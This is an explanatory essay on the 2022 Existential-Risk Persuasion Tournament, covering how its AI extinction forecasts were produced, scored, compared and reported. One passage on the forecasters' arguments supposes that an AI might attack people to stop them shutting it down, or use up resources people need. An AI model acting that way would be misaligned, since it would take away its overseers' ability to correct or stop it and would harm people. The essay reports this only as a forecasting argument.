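# How commentators read the AI extinction forecasts of the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

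## The tournament and the numbers it produced

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting study of threats to humanity, chiefly artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose work builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research into prediction, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters had records of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that were settled within about two years. The experts had professional knowledge of one of the risks. Both groups gave probabilities for the same events and then spent months trying to change each other's minds.

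The participants mostly failed to persuade one another, and they ended furthest apart on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Someone with no settled view on AI risk will have trouble deferring to better-informed people, because the two obvious groups to defer to differ by a factor of about eight.

### Who took part and what they did

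The institute's own texts are unreliable on the headcount. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute in 2023, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This cannot be right, because the same write-up lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. The two figures were almost certainly swapped, and the correct split is 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

The organisers decided which participants counted as experts. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements after a group discussion, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The experts covered several fields, and some were generalists in existential risk. Only about 30 counted as experts on AI. All of them had applied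 to take part, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first gave probabilities and written reasons on their own. The organisers then put them into teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they merged these into mixed teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage each team read another team's summary, and its members could revise their forecasts once more. Participants argued in written comment threads, mostly under usernames, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

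Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then four months of discussion had produced very little movement: neither side materially shifted the other, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, put it in the journal version of the results. (Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the institute's research director.)

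### What counted as extinction and as catastrophe

For the extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause humanity to die out, or reduce the world population below 5,000, by a given date. For the catastrophe question, they estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. With about eight billion people alive, the threshold was about 800 million deaths.

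Both definitions are based on how many people die. A future in which AI systems take permanent control of the world but leave most people alive would therefore count as neither an extinction nor a catastrophe, though many AI-risk researchers would see it as the loss of the future they hoped for. This matters when comparing the tournament's numbers with a "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10% estimate for AI, from *The Precipice* (2020), is broader than the tournament's forecasts because it covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and it has a later deadline of 2120.

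The 5,000 threshold also had some effect on the debate. One argument for low forecasts that Hadshar collects from the team rationales is that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. This supports a low forecast for extinction, but it is a much weaker reason for a low forecast for catastrophe and has almost no bearing on whether humans stay in charge.

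### Scoring a forecast about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy once the outcome is known. A common rule is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% receives a penalty of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 20% receives 0.64. The rule is popular because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

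For a question about 2100, nobody can compute the penalty until then, when most of the forecasters will be dead, and if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to compute it. The long-run questions therefore needed a substitute for known outcomes. Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions can already be scored. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next large batch comes due in 2030.

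The substitute was reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the basic form a few months before the tournament. Skilled forecasters are randomly assigned to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's answers.

Suppose two teams, Red and Blue, estimate the probability that a volcanic eruption will kill a million people before 2100. Blue's five members privately answer 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 20%, so their median is 4%. On the Red team, Ana predicts that Blue's median will be 5% and Ben predicts 15%. Ana is off by one percentage point and Ben by eleven, so Ana can receive her bonus that afternoon instead of waiting until 2100.

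Suppose Ana knows only that Blue's members are careful people who have read the same geology. Her best guess at their answer is then her own best reading of the evidence about volcanoes, so she has a reason to study it. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, from 2021, explains this as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without talking because each expects the others to pick it. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to pick. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make the same argument in terms of game theory. They want rules whose only equilibrium (a state where nobody gains by changing strategy alone) is for people to study the question and report their best guess. The rules therefore have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

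But suppose Ana has known all five Blue members for years and knows that they dismiss talk of disasters. She should then predict 1%, whatever she thinks about volcanoes, and she would be rewarded for knowing the members of Blue.

There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on questions whose answers can be checked. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports a study that randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. Nobody can yet test whether this result carries over to events eight decades away.

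The tournament used a variant of reciprocal scoring. Hadshar explains that for dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so a participant's own forecast for 2100, the figure now commonly quoted, did not directly affect their score.

Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Hadshar acknowledges that this may reflect a small social circle whose members had already discussed many forecasts with each other. Within both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and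 the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Part of this pattern could come from how the scoring works. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts, which lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not they are right about AI.

### The AI figures

The table gives the medians from Hadshar's write-up. The last column gives the range of the middle half of the answers (25th to 75th percentile), which Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The superforecasters' 25th percentile is too close to zero to read off the chart they used.

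| Outcome caused by AI | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Middle half of answers, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | – |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | – |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | near 0% to 1% |
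| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is 7.9 times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is 5.6 times as high. Hadshar rounds these ratios to "around 10 times" and "around four times", which exaggerates the difference between them. In percentage points, the gap is larger for catastrophe (almost 10 points) than for extinction (2.6 points), so a writer can use either measure to make the disagreement look large.

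The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction is about 18% of their median for AI catastrophe, and for the experts the share is 25%. This suggests that the two groups don't differ very much on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone, including people in remote villages. Most of the eightfold gap between their extinction forecasts seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people in the first place. The comparison is only approximate, since the medians for the two questions may belong to different people.

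The ratio is far larger at the earlier dates. For extinction, it is about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. When both numbers are this small, the difference between one person's 0.02% and another's 0.0001% may not reflect a very firm disagreement.

### The other 1% and 6%

The tournament also asked about extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster said 1%, and the median expert across all fields said 6%. For catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 9% and 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute led its announcement with these figures, and people have been mistaking them for AI figures ever since. In a 2024 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger first gives 6% and 1% correctly as the totals and later, hedging with "I think", recalls the same pair as the AI numbers. This mistake doubles the experts'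 estimate of AI extinction risk and nearly triples the superforecasters'.

The same pair of numbers also appears in a forecast that is about AI, which adds to the confusion. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave their probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. These forecasts are conditional and do not indicate how likely AGI is to arrive by 2070.

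Superforecasters thought AI was much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, at 0.38% against 0.074%. But they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13% for AI.

### What a group's median stands for

Half the group answered at or above the median and half at or below it. The organisers had reason to use the median, because one person who answers 90% can raise an average a lot but hardly changes a median. But phrases like "superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" wrongly suggest that the superforecasters shared an opinion.

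The two groups' forecasts overlap. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more. Forecasts vary more within each group than between the groups. The experts' 75th-percentile forecast is 48 times their 25th-percentile forecast.

The individual answers vary even more. A forum analysis, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, covers 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100 from participants of every kind. Seven were exactly zero, which implies certainty that it will not happen, and six of those came from superforecasters. Among the rest, the highest answer works out at roughly a 92% chance by 2100, and the lowest at about one in a hundred billion. The analysis converts each answer into an annual risk and finds that the mean is about nine times the median. For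 the pooled participants, choosing between the mean and the median therefore makes as much difference as choosing between superforecasters and experts.

The median of 29 forecasts is the fifteenth in order, so it can change when some participants are left out. Hadshar recalculated the medians from the same tournament forecasts, including only participants who answered the follow-up survey. The median extinction forecast fell from 3% to 2% when the number of experts dropped from 29 to 21, and from 0.38% to 0.225% when the number of superforecasters dropped from 88 to 78.

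The median also does not measure how unsure the forecasters were. The working paper gives 95% confidence intervals around its medians, and some readers thought the narrow intervals showed confidence about the future. For extinction from all causes, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval is only about twice the lower end. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that such an interval describes uncertainty about what the median person of that type would say. It would be narrow for any large group whose answers bunch near the middle, even if every member considered their answer a guess.

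### Four possible responses

A reader can respond to these figures in four ways. Three involve deference, which here means moving one's own probability toward someone else's because of who they are, without being persuaded by their arguments.

One response is to believe the superforecasters, who have a record of being right, but only on questions lasting months or a couple of years. Another is to believe the AI experts, who know the technology, though a person can understand how a system works and still be poor at estimating the probability of its effects on the world.

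Readers can also combine the two groups' forecasts, on the view that each group has something the other lacks, but the result depends on the method. The simple average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), which suits numbers that differ by large factors, is 1.1%. Both methods weight the groups equally, which is a judgment that they deserve equal trust.

The remaining response is to rely on neither group's forecast. Some people have thought about AI for themselves, reached a probability well above or below both medians, and see no reason to give it up because 88 or 29 other people disagree. Others hold that nobody, themselves included, can put a meaningful probability on the event.

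## How the institute and the press presented the gap in 2023

When the institute published its results in July 2023, it recommended none of these four responses. It released a short announcement, a 754-page working paper and a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users are unusually interested in existential risk. In the post on AI risk, Hadshar asks what readers can learn from the forecasts, and her answer begins "This is unclear". She says it depends on what the reader already believed about when advanced AI will arrive, and on which group the reader expects to be more accurate.

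This is little help to readers who want to know which group is more accurate, but it is hard to see what else the institute could have written. The tournament recorded what two groups of people believed about 2100, which nobody can check yet. Hadshar says there is limited evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, whether superforecasters or experts would do better on this subject, and whether people who predict other forecasters' answers well also predict the distant future well.

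The participants had faced the same problem before readers did, and hardly any of them deferred. According to the abstract of the working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the most pressing practical question for future work is why neither group's forecasts persuaded the other. The abstract also raises the scientific puzzle of why rational people with a financial reason to persuade one another failed to converge after exchanging millions of words. Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

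### Reasons to trust the forecasts

Hadshar gives several reasons why the tournament's forecasts might be better than earlier estimates of AI risk. Participants spent far longer on the questions than people who answer an ordinary survey, and they could earn money for accuracy. Since this was true of both superforecasters and experts, it is no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

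Other items on her list are relevant to the choice between the groups. Superforecasters have a history of accurate forecasts, and they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists who share a field. But there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, long time horizons, or unprecedented events.

Hadshar's list includes no positive reason to trust the AI experts, not even the obvious one that they know how AI systems work and follow the research. It covers only the superforecasters' strengths and weaknesses, although the institute's announcement says that both groups have "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

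She also compares the forecasts with other people's estimates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave 5% by 2070, a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave 5% by 2100, the forecasting website Metaculus gave 1.9% by 2100, and a writer named Fodor gave 0.0005% by 2120. The definitions and deadlines differ, so the comparison is loose. The experts' 3% is near the middle of her list, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is below everything on it except Fodor's estimate. Several of the higher estimates came from people who study existential risk and read one another's work, so the experts' place on the list isn't strong evidence that they are right.

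Another result in the announcement makes the experts' knowledge of AI look less decisive. Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't help a person judge whether nuclear deterrence will hold. If the same people are worried about all three risks, some of their worry about AI probably comes from a general view that civilisation is fragile, and some of the superforecasters' calm may come from a general view that it's robust. Another possible explanation is that someone who expects powerful AI soon might reasonably expect it to make engineered pandemics and wars more dangerous too.

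Readers of the announcement also noticed that in the institute's separate survey of the public, people gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. One reader wondered whether the experts' estimates were also a product of the question format. An institute employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it had probably affected the participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but pointed out that an effect smaller than a factor of a million could still be large. Nobody had tested it on the experts or the superforecasters, and even a thousandth of the effect on the public would be a factor of a thousand, far more than the eightfold gap.

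### Good predictors of other people gave lower numbers

One of the institute's findings did favour a side. The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates, and the pattern held for every source of risk the tournament covered. For AI, Hadshar compares the top-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group:

| Outcome caused by AI, by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top-fifth superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-fifth AI experts |
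|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top-scoring experts and superforecasters disagreed much less than the full groups did. The experts' median for catastrophe was 1.6 times the superforecasters', compared with 5.6 times in the full groups. For extinction, the ratio fell from about eight to under three. Most of the narrowing came from the experts, whose top fifth had a median for catastrophe one quarter that of the full expert group. The top superforecasters gave nearly the same answer as other superforecasters.

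Hadshar says there is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. If they are more accurate on long-range questions too, their low forecasts for 2100 deserve extra weight. She considers the link plausible but says there isn't enough evidence to establish it, and tells readers to use their own judgment.

Her caveat that superforecasters may know one another's views would explain why they scored better than experts, but not why the experts with the best scores gave lower numbers than other experts.

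Another explanation, which covers both groups, is that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do. Suppose an expert called Cara thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and another called Dev thinks it has a 0.3% chance. Each guesses the superforecasters' median by adjusting their own estimate only a little toward what they've heard. Cara guesses 5% and Dev guesses 0.3%. The actual median is 0.38%, so Dev gets the better score, though he may know less about AI than Cara does. Karger and colleagues found Cara's error among strong believers in AI risk.

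Dev's habit would hurt him when he guesses the experts' median, which is 3%, but perhaps not by much. If the scoring counts errors in percentage points, a guess of 0.3% misses by 2.7 points, compared with 7 for a guess of 10%, and no guess below the median can miss by more than 3.

So the same pattern would appear whether or not the low forecasts were right. If the institute had recruited 88 superforecasters who mostly thought extinction was 10% likely, Cara would have scored better at guessing their median. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so their median was one person's answer, which is a weak basis for telling everyone else to worry less.

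### The arguments and the survey after the tournament

The institute also published the arguments behind the forecasts. Hadshar found two central disputes in the team rationales. One was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Doubters argued that AI might need new breakthroughs because larger models might not keep performing better. They also said that earlier predictions about advanced AI had a poor record. Others replied that recent progress was impressive and had come faster than people predicted.

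The other central dispute was whether an advanced AI would have any practical way to kill so many people. Some teams thought it might, suggesting bioweapons, nuclear weapons, tiny robots and attacks on supply chains, and they noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. The sceptics replied that humans would defend themselves and that AI could improve security as well as damage it.

Participants also disagreed about AI systems' motives. Some thought the systems would have no ill intent. Others thought a system might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources that people need to survive, without any malice. They disagreed, too, about whether people would give AI control of critical systems. Some expected people to see this as too risky, and others expected them to do it anyway because it would be much more efficient.

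The survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the dispute over timing mattered. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that advanced AI had arrived by 2070. If the groups disagreed only about when AI would arrive, their estimates should have converged. The survey used two versions of this assumption, one for AGI and one for transformative AI (TAI). It defined TAI's arrival as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year.

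The table gives the medians Hadshar reports. The top row has the tournament forecasts of people who also answered the survey, so it covers roughly the same participants as the rows below it.

| Forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
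| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, if TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The gap for 2100 narrows when both groups assume AGI by 2070, but the experts' median is still six times the superforecasters'. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen after AGI arrives. The groups are much closer when the deadline moves to 2200, because the superforecasters' forecast triples while the experts' hardly changes. This suggests that many superforecasters thought AGI could be dangerous but expected the danger to take longer to arise.

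In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of TAI by 2070, according to the companion post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Multiplying the 13% chance of AGI by a 1% chance of extinction gives 0.13%, a little over half of the superforecasters' 0.225%. The rest would have to come from scenarios in which AI kills everyone but AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, for example because it arrives in 2080. Medians from different questions don't have to fit together, so this is only a rough guide to what a typical superforecaster may have had in mind. Still, a reader who expects AGI much sooner than the superforecasters did can't accept their 0.38% as it stands, even if that reader trusts their judgment about everything else.

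Hadshar summarises the survey by saying that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecast of extinction if AGI or TAI arrives by 2070. But this compares answers to two different questions. The tournament asked for the chance that AI causes extinction, while the survey question, as she quotes it, asked for the chance of human extinction without naming a cause, so an asteroid or a nuclear war would count. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100, with no assumption about AGI, was also 1%. Some of the apparent rise may therefore come from the change in wording, and it's even possible that the typical superforecaster thought the arrival of AGI made little difference to the total risk of extinction.

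### What participants would do with money and researchers

The groups were much closer on what to do about AI than on how likely it was to kill everyone. The institute asked all participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks. It also asked how they would divide $50 billion among the risks in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Participants answered these questions before and after the tournament.

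Two groups each answered three questions in two surveys, which gave twelve sets of answers. AI received the largest share in eleven of them. In the other, the superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament and gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

Hadshar suggests that this was because participants thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the time. Someone can believe that nuclear war deserves more money overall and still give the next $10,000 to AI, if governments already spend heavily on nuclear risk and almost nothing on AI. The superforecasters' forecasts fit this explanation, because they thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar notes that readers could find this comparison reassuring, because superforecasters did not think AI was the main catastrophic risk, or worrying, because they thought it was about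 half as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

She also lists reasons why the probability might not determine what a person should do. If nobody can reduce the risk, its size makes no practical difference. If current spending is low enough, more spending may be worthwhile even when the risk is small. Someone choosing a career may care more about which work suits them than about whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%.

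These are good points, but the survey doesn't show that the eightfold gap is unimportant. The questions were about money already set aside for existential risks, so participants never had to choose between AI safety and, say, malaria nets. Suppose a programme would reduce the risk of AI extinction by a thousandth of its current level. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 240,000 lives if the risk is 3% and about 30,000 if the risk is 0.38%. AI might come first among existential risks in both cases, but a government deciding how much to spend on the programme would still want to know which number is right.

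### The Economist and the outlets that followed it

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* appeared on 10 July 2023. The headline was about AI, although the tournament covered several risks, and the line below it said that superforecasters were more optimistic about the future than AI experts. The article opens in 1945, with the physicist Enrico Fermi inviting his colleagues to bet on whether the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere. It then turns to a one-sentence statement from May 2023, signed by prominent AI researchers and others, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

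The Fermi story is a good opening, but as the article mentions, another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that the fire was almost certainly impossible. Nobody has a calculation like that for AI, so people have to ask whose judgment to trust.

The article reported the AI figures correctly, judging by the passage quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* It gave both groups' medians for catastrophe and extinction, so readers did not have to separate them from the totals for all risks.

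Digital Watch, a news site about digital policy, also summarised the reasons for the gap. Superforecasters accepted that AI could be a "force multiplier", making other dangers worse, but were less sure about the dangers specific to AI. The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI and how far human intelligence could deal with the risks. These explanations fit the post-tournament survey fairly well, since they mostly concern what happens once powerful AI exists. The groups may also agree somewhat more than their AI forecasts suggest, because if a superforecaster thinks AI will make nuclear war or pandemics more likely, some of that worry may show up in the forecasts for those risks instead of the forecast for AI.

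The Economist's article, which ran in print as *Bringing down the curtain* (2023), ended by describing the institute's plan to collect more evidence, without telling readers to believe either group. Participants had answered shorter-run questions about early-warning signs, such as how much computing power companies would use in large AI training runs and what would happen to nuclear arms-control treaties. The hope was that the outcomes, some due by 2024 and others by 2030, would show "whose predictions to take more seriously", and so how worried readers should be.

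Advising readers to wait before deferring to either group is sensible when nobody can yet check the main question. But it works only if accuracy over a few years is a guide to accuracy about 2100. The institute hoped to study that link by comparing results from 2024, 2030 and 2050. The groups also have to disagree about the short-run questions. If both give a 60% chance that a training run will pass some size by 2024, they get the same score whatever happens.

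A comment on the institute's announcement quotes the working paper's finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. The two groups had very different forecasts for 2100, but their agreement about the next few years was already a reason to doubt that early results would show which group was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later reported that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

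Shorter notices of the article left out much of this. Digital Watch asks in its headline why superforecasters are more optimistic and gives reasons for the difference without saying which group readers should believe. It omits the plan to test the groups, the small number of AI experts and the agreement on where extra money should go. A reader could easily conclude that superforecasters saw no reason to work on AI risk. The University of Pennsylvania, where Tetlock is a professor, summarised the article in a single sentence in Penn Today's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, saying that he co-published a working paper that forecast the probability of an AI Armageddon. The sentence mentions neither group and gives no number, so the paper sounds as if it contained one forecast.

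The investing magazine Luckbox led its article *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* with the disagreement, stating under the headline that the two groups can't agree on humanity's fate. The opening describes AI experts as a little apprehensive and the forecasters as much less concerned. It calls the chance of extinction slim but the experts' 12% chance of catastrophe frightening.

Luckbox also gives the experts' 3% as their forecast "in a dire scenario", which makes it sound conditional on a disaster, but 3% was their overall estimate. It reports the superforecasters' figure only as less than 1%. That's true, but a reader comparing the two figures will probably picture a gap of three or four times, about half its real size.

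## Scott Alexander on whether a reader may disagree with both groups

In July 2023 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote a post about whether he was allowed to look at the results and still disagree with both groups. He put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, which is 11 times the AI experts' median and 87 times the superforecasters'. Deferring fully to either group would have meant giving up nearly all of his estimate. Most press coverage instead treated the gap as a disagreement between the two groups, one of which would turn out to be nearer the truth.

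Alexander begins the post with the organisers' hopes, in a passage that also appears in the notes to Jeremiah Prophet's podcast reading, *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). The organisers hoped that experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, prizes would encourage accuracy, and the two groups would converge on good forecasts. Alexander then reports that they didn't.

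### Why he found the study hard to dismiss

Alexander thinks ordinary people may sometimes disagree with experts, because experts can have incentives to say things they don't believe, and many of them are bad at statistics and prediction. As an example, one of his readers recalled that early in the covid-19 pandemic, health officials put the fatality rate at around 0.01% when 0.4% of the whole population of Bergamo, in Italy, had already died. Someone without a degree in virology could see that the rate there had to be at least 0.4%, even if everyone in Bergamo had been infected.

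Excuses like these did not seem to apply to the tournament. The organisers had paid participants to forecast carefully, and half of them were superforecasters, who are known for predicting well. Alexander wrote that all his usual arguments had been "stripped away", and that someone could have designed the study on purpose to make him sweat. He did not want to resemble a moon-landing denier, or an airline passenger who thinks he should take over from the pilot.

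Alexander probably judged the incentives too favorably. The reciprocal score did not directly depend on a participant's own forecast for 2100, so participants had no obvious reason to lie about that forecast, but they also earned no bonus for getting it right.

### His reasons for discounting the results

Alexander suspected that many participants had never come across the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. A couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb them. He thought this could also be true of the AI experts if, for example, they made robot arms.

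This objection is stronger against the superforecasters than against the experts. According to the institute's report, which one participant quoted under the post, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a common topic. The 42% covers experts in every field, so some of the 30 or so AI experts may still have been people who work on robot arms. But it is hard to believe that most of the experts were new to AI risk.

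Alexander also found the sceptics' arguments weak, describing them as the same "dumb arguments" he was used to rolling his eyes at. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, was also unimpressed. This may be a good reason to disagree with the sceptics, but it is an odd way to decide whether to defer to them, because deferring to people means trusting their judgement even when their arguments don't persuade you.

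Alexander's most concrete reason was an early forecasting error. Participants had forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than five months after forecasts closed. Its training seems to have cost around $60 million, though that figure is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, the superforecasters' median was already too low with more than a year to go.

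A user of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that low forecasts on a question like this tend to be proven wrong first, because the record for the most expensive training run can only go up. A forecast of $35 million is wrong as soon as one company spends $60 million, but nobody could have shown that a forecast of $500 million was too high until the end of 2024. Anyone who checks the results early will therefore see the cautious forecasters' mistakes before the bold forecasters'.

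The missed forecast of training costs is still some evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI was moving, and questions scored later added to that evidence. But it is only weak evidence about human extinction. Much of the superforecasters' case was that people in remote places would be hard to kill, which doubling a company's computing budget doesn't change.

None of these reasons justifies an estimate of 33%, either. If the superforecasters didn't know the arguments and were too cautious about AI progress, a reader should trust them less and the AI experts more. But three quarters of the AI experts answered 12% or less. To keep his estimate of 33%, Alexander also needed a reason to discount the experts, and his only reasons were the guess about robot arms and his low opinion of the arguments.

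### Whether the participants' refusal to update excuses everyone else

Alexander also noticed that the participants had been in his position and had not deferred. He said that both groups had thus endorsed not updating, and asked, "And who am I to disagree with such luminaries?"

Dickens (2025) quotes this joke in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* while explaining why he kept his own estimate of 50%. Like Toby Ord's 10%, his figure is for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. On most questions, Dickens adopts a prediction site's combined forecast, and he wanted a number for existential risk that he could adopt the same way. But when he read the experts' 3%, he noticed that his beliefs did not change.

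The joke has some merit. The participants had spent months reading each other's reasons, so they knew better than an outsider whether the other group was worth listening to. Superforecasters are also supposed to be good at weighing other people's opinions. If they still gave the AI experts' view little weight, perhaps it deserved little.

But people can fail to follow a good rule. If both groups had moved to the midpoint of their medians, 1.69%, their average penalty under the Brier score would have been 0.00017 lower, which is the square of half the distance between 0.38% and 3%. The improvement is tiny because both forecasts are close to zero, but it's the same whether or not AI causes extinction. One group would have scored worse by moving, and each presumably thought it would be that group, though only one could be right.

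The participants' example also fits Alexander's 33% forecast poorly. A superforecaster who ignored the experts still had dozens of other superforecasters who gave similar answers, and many experts had peers who agreed with them too. Alexander's forecast was well above both groups' medians. Each group may have been right to ignore the other, but most people in both would have told him that his number was far too high.

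If the forecasters' behaviour is a reason for Alexander to keep his own view, he is deferring to them about how to treat other people's opinions. It would be strange to trust them on that but give no weight to what they said about AI, the subject they had spent the summer on.

### Acting on one number and reporting another

Alexander did not think he had a formula for deciding whether a reader may disagree with both groups. He describes one account of updating, which he calls the inside view theory, in which a person consults the "mysterious lobe" of the brain that handles such things. An inside view comes from reasoning about the particulars of a case, such as how AI systems work and what goals they might have, while an outside view comes from how similar cases turned out. For a blogger who disagrees with a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, the similar cases are other people who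 disagreed with such panels, and most of them were wrong.

As a compromise, Alexander suggests acting on the outside view "in order to be a good citizen" while keeping the inside-view estimate. A person who thinks the risk is 33% would then donate, vote and choose a job as if it were much lower, but would still answer "33%" when asked what they think.

Keeping the original estimate stops other people from counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Erin studies AI risk and puts it at 30%, while Farid studies it independently and puts it at 3%. Erin hears Farid's estimate, averages it with her own and tells everyone 16.5%. Grace, who has not studied the question, averages what the two of them tell her and gets 9.75%. She thinks she has weighted them equally, but she has given Farid's research three quarters of the weight and Erin's only a quarter. If Erin had kept saying 30%, Grace would have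 got 16.5%.

The problem gets worse with more people. If the next person averages the estimates of Erin, Farid and Grace, Farid's research counts again through both Erin's and Grace's. Everyone's estimates converge, and many people appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

This makes the participants' stubbornness look better than it did under the Brier score. If the superforecasters and experts had all moved to 1.69%, a reader in 2023 would have seen one number and not known that two informed groups had disagreed by a factor of eight. Because they hardly moved, the two medians still show roughly what each group thought, and readers can average them themselves.

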